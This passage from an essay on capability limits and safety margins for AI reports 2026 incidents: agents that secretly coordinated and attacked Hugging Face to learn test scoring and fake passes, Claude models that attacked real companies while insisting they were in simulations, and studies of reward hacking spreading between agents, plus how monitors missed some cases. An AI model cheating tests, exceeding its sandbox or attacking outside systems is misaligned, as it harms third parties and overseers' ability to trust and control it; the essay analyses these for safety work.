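Any reserve below such a limit could disappear quickly. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Crossing Pachocki's window, which is 0.02 wide, would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the old rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one.

Davidmanheim objects that the companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and would make the models look closer to any fixed limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development, partly because companies could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and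 still predict ordinary text badly.

Kaplan's more worrying objection, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), is that a cap on pretraining loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI's earlier report on the July 2026 attack, described below, gives a reason to take this seriously. OpenAI reviewed the training of a model that later attacked another company and found that cheating had increased during reinforcement learning, because cheats sometimes earned a reward.

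A limit on resources would avoid the need to measure ability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, and leave them free to use the rest on safety research. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress. The drawback is that companies, and everyone who would benefit from better models, would have to wait longer for them.

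The comparison with a hanger's load is weakest on units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has steps of equal size, like degrees Celsius. A limit only requires people to agree on which models are above it and which are below, but a margin is a distance, so measuring it requires equal steps.

### Misconduct, settings and numbers

A limit on ability mainly affects the last term of the formula, the damage. How often agents misbehave also depends on how developers trained them and where people use them, and the number of agents is a business decision. A company that halves the damage each agent can do and then runs a hundred times as many agents raises the expected harm fiftyfold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges part of this problem in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which warns that capability thresholds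 alone may miss how people use a system after its release.

A less capable model might be more harmful in some failures. For example, a model with poor judgement may mistake a real company for a practice target, an error that a better model might avoid. Toxicologists similarly assume that less is safer when they divide a dose by 100, and this assumption fails for vitamins because too little is also harmful.

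Three sets of evidence from 2026 make it possible to check both arguments against real behaviour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without open internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

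Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. They attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass, and their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

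Most elements of the attack had been seen before. OpenAI calls cheating on tests a long-standing problem, and METR had already documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test, found agents using an improvised message board, and decided that the run did not need to stop, much as NASA kept flying after seeing damaged O-rings on earlier flights. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It knows of no earlier case in which a group of agents attacked anyone without authorisation, so the combination was new. But the attack looks more like an underappreciated risk than an unknown failure mode.

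A lower limit on ability might well have prevented the break-in, because the agents had to find flaws nobody knew about, but it probably would not have prevented the cheating. The limit would also have had to be low enough to account for what agents can do together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. If a developer measures its buffer on single agents, the buffer may be much smaller than the developer thinks when a thousand agents work together.

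OpenAI had listed hacking as a danger. But at the lower of its two thresholds, the company's policy required security controls during development and full safeguards only before deployment. The research model was never meant to be deployed, so OpenAI had named the ability but given much less attention to the setting in which the failure occurred.

In an experiment after the attack, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software it uses in its public products. In some conditions, their tendency to break into outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100, although they were no less capable. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test environments. Even so, a reduction that large would be hard to get from any plausible buffer.

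Testing for one danger also exposed OpenAI to another. It had switched off safeguards and let agents work for a very long time because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. The 22 percent of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed there. AISI's advice to raise token budgets until scores stop rising is sound for measuring ability, but following it also gives agents stuck on an impossible task more time to look for a way around it.

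### Claude models on the real internet

Anthropic's incidents are harder to attribute to excess capability. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Each case involved a different model, from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos 5, and no agent worked with another.

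Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 reached the same wrong conclusion, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran that model from points before it stopped, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

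Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems, which it describes as biased reasoning and recklessness, and it does not regard them as new kinds of failure. But it admits that its tests before release "did not anticipate" these incidents, because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Boeing's engineers similarly left salt out of their fatigue tests.

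A capability limit would have had to be below Opus 4.6 to prevent all four incidents. In February 2026, Anthropic found that the finished version of that model was still below the company's threshold for automating AI research, so a model can be below one listed threshold and still break into somebody's systems.

More capable models did not consistently behave worse, either. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. By the formula above, a newer model would have to do about 2.7 times as much damage each time (0.8 / 0.3) to be as dangerous as Mythos 5. That is possible. The newer models also acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

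Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is persuasive because every attack went through the internet connection, and removing the connection is a remedy that does not depend on why a model misbehaves.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests for each problem was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete.

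Only 7 percent of the agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave teams a shared file showing what their teammates had submitted. When the file contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated, but when it contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent did. The agents were copies of the same model in both conditions, so their underlying ability had not changed. A developer who limited only ability would have to cut the damage from each cheat to less than a twentieth of its original level to offset that increase.

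The older GPT-4.1 reacted similarly. One accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent, and two small open models were also affected. Claude Opus 5.5, far more capable than these three, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A capability limit strict enough to keep out GPT-4.1 would therefore also have kept out the best-behaved model in the study. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, since other researchers found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

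Researchers could have expected the result, because psychologists had long known that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so, and earlier studies in 2026 had shown cheating spreading between agents. But none of the entries in METR's comparison describes it.

Defenders of a general limit can fairly reply that nobody was hurt. A weak model that cheats at programming exercises does little damage, but the same behavior in a model that runs a power grid could do a great deal. In all three sets of evidence, a limit on ability would have done more to reduce the consequences than to stop the misconduct. All three also give only indirect evidence about failures that nobody has thought of, because somebody had already seen a version of each failure.

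### Safety reserves in machine learning

The idea of giving AI systems a safety reserve is older than capability thresholds. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) took the four groups of safety principles that Möller and Hansson used and looked for an equivalent of each in machine learning. At the time, people worried mostly about predictive models, such as those used for medical diagnosis, being applied to patients unlike those in their training data.

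Varshney used θ for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use. R(θ) is a model's error under those conditions, and R*(θ) is the lowest error that any model could achieve if its designer knew θ in advance. The reserve is then

safety factor = the largest value of R(θ) / R*(θ)

safety margin = the largest value of R(θ) − R*(θ)

and the designer chooses the model that makes one of these as small as possible. Here a small factor is better, because it measures how far a model could fall short.

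Suppose the lowest possible error is 2 percent in a familiar hospital and 4 percent in an unfamiliar one. Model A has errors of 2 and 20 percent, so its error is at worst 5 times the lowest possible. Model B has errors of 4 and 8 percent, so its error is at worst twice the lowest possible. Varshney's rule favours model B, although it makes twice as many mistakes as model A in the familiar hospital. The designer doesn't need to know why the second hospital is different, but somebody must decide how different a hospital could be, much as the engineer choosing between factors of 2 and 20 had to assume how much an unknown process could weaken the steel.

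*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) repeated the four strategies. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) defined the safety margin as the gap between a model's performance in training and its performance on the road. Both papers treat failure as a wrong prediction, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face failed by doing difficult things that they should not have done, and they did them well.

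Another of Varshney's strategies, closer to what AI companies do now, is for a model to "fail safely" by declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Varshney warned against using the model's own confidence to decide when to do this, because confidence means little in cases unlike the training data, and preferred to send every rare case to a person. Mythos 5's confidence that it was in a simulation illustrates the danger.

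### Reserves outside the model

Some current reserves limit what a model can access rather than what it can do. They protect against a failure nobody has listed if it has to pass through the same barrier.

Since the attack, OpenAI has argued for several independent controls on each route, assuming that any one of them may fail. High-risk tests now run behind two separate layers of network isolation. Anthropic says that some of its new measures go further than its incidents required. Researchers bear much of the burden. OpenAI had let agents reach some shared services because the work needed them, and it now grants some kinds of web access only case by case.

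The layers must also fail for different reasons, as Hansson's example of two valves shows. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

**Limited permissions.** OpenAI also recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires. This makes agents less useful, and someone has to decide what each task requires, but the limits are still needed where isolation is impossible. Anthropic mentions a separate case in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK's AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

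Wortman and Kee's advice to increase production gradually and Downer's account of small steps in aviation both apply to releasing AI in stages. OpenAI is doing a version of this by allowing its suspended models back one type of work at a time. Staged release causes delay and lost sales. It also has to start before release day, because the break-ins at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's exercises happened during tests, when a buffer that began at release would not yet have been in place. The stages also have to increase the number of agents working together, because even 300 clean runs by single agents would be almost no evidence about how a team of 300 would behave. Vaid therefore recommends testing agents while they can see one another's graded work.

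OpenAI's new monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the system would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If responding takes an hour, that is a safety factor of at least 24 in time. In July, the agents lost their access to Hugging Face on the 13th, and OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity on its own systems until the 19th. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI built the system after it knew what to look for. The rule also interrupts experiments unnecessarily whenever staff cannot identify a false alarm within half an hour.

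It is easier to stop an AI failure than to undo its effects. In one of Vaid's experiments, 68 percent of agents still copied a cheat after a note said that an audit had reversed its acceptance, down from 96 percent. After a warning from an honest agent, 20 percent cheated if the system had not labelled the cheat as accepted, but 82 percent did if it had. OpenAI had a similar problem on its own systems on 19 July, when agents running a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind, so shutting down the first model would not have been enough.
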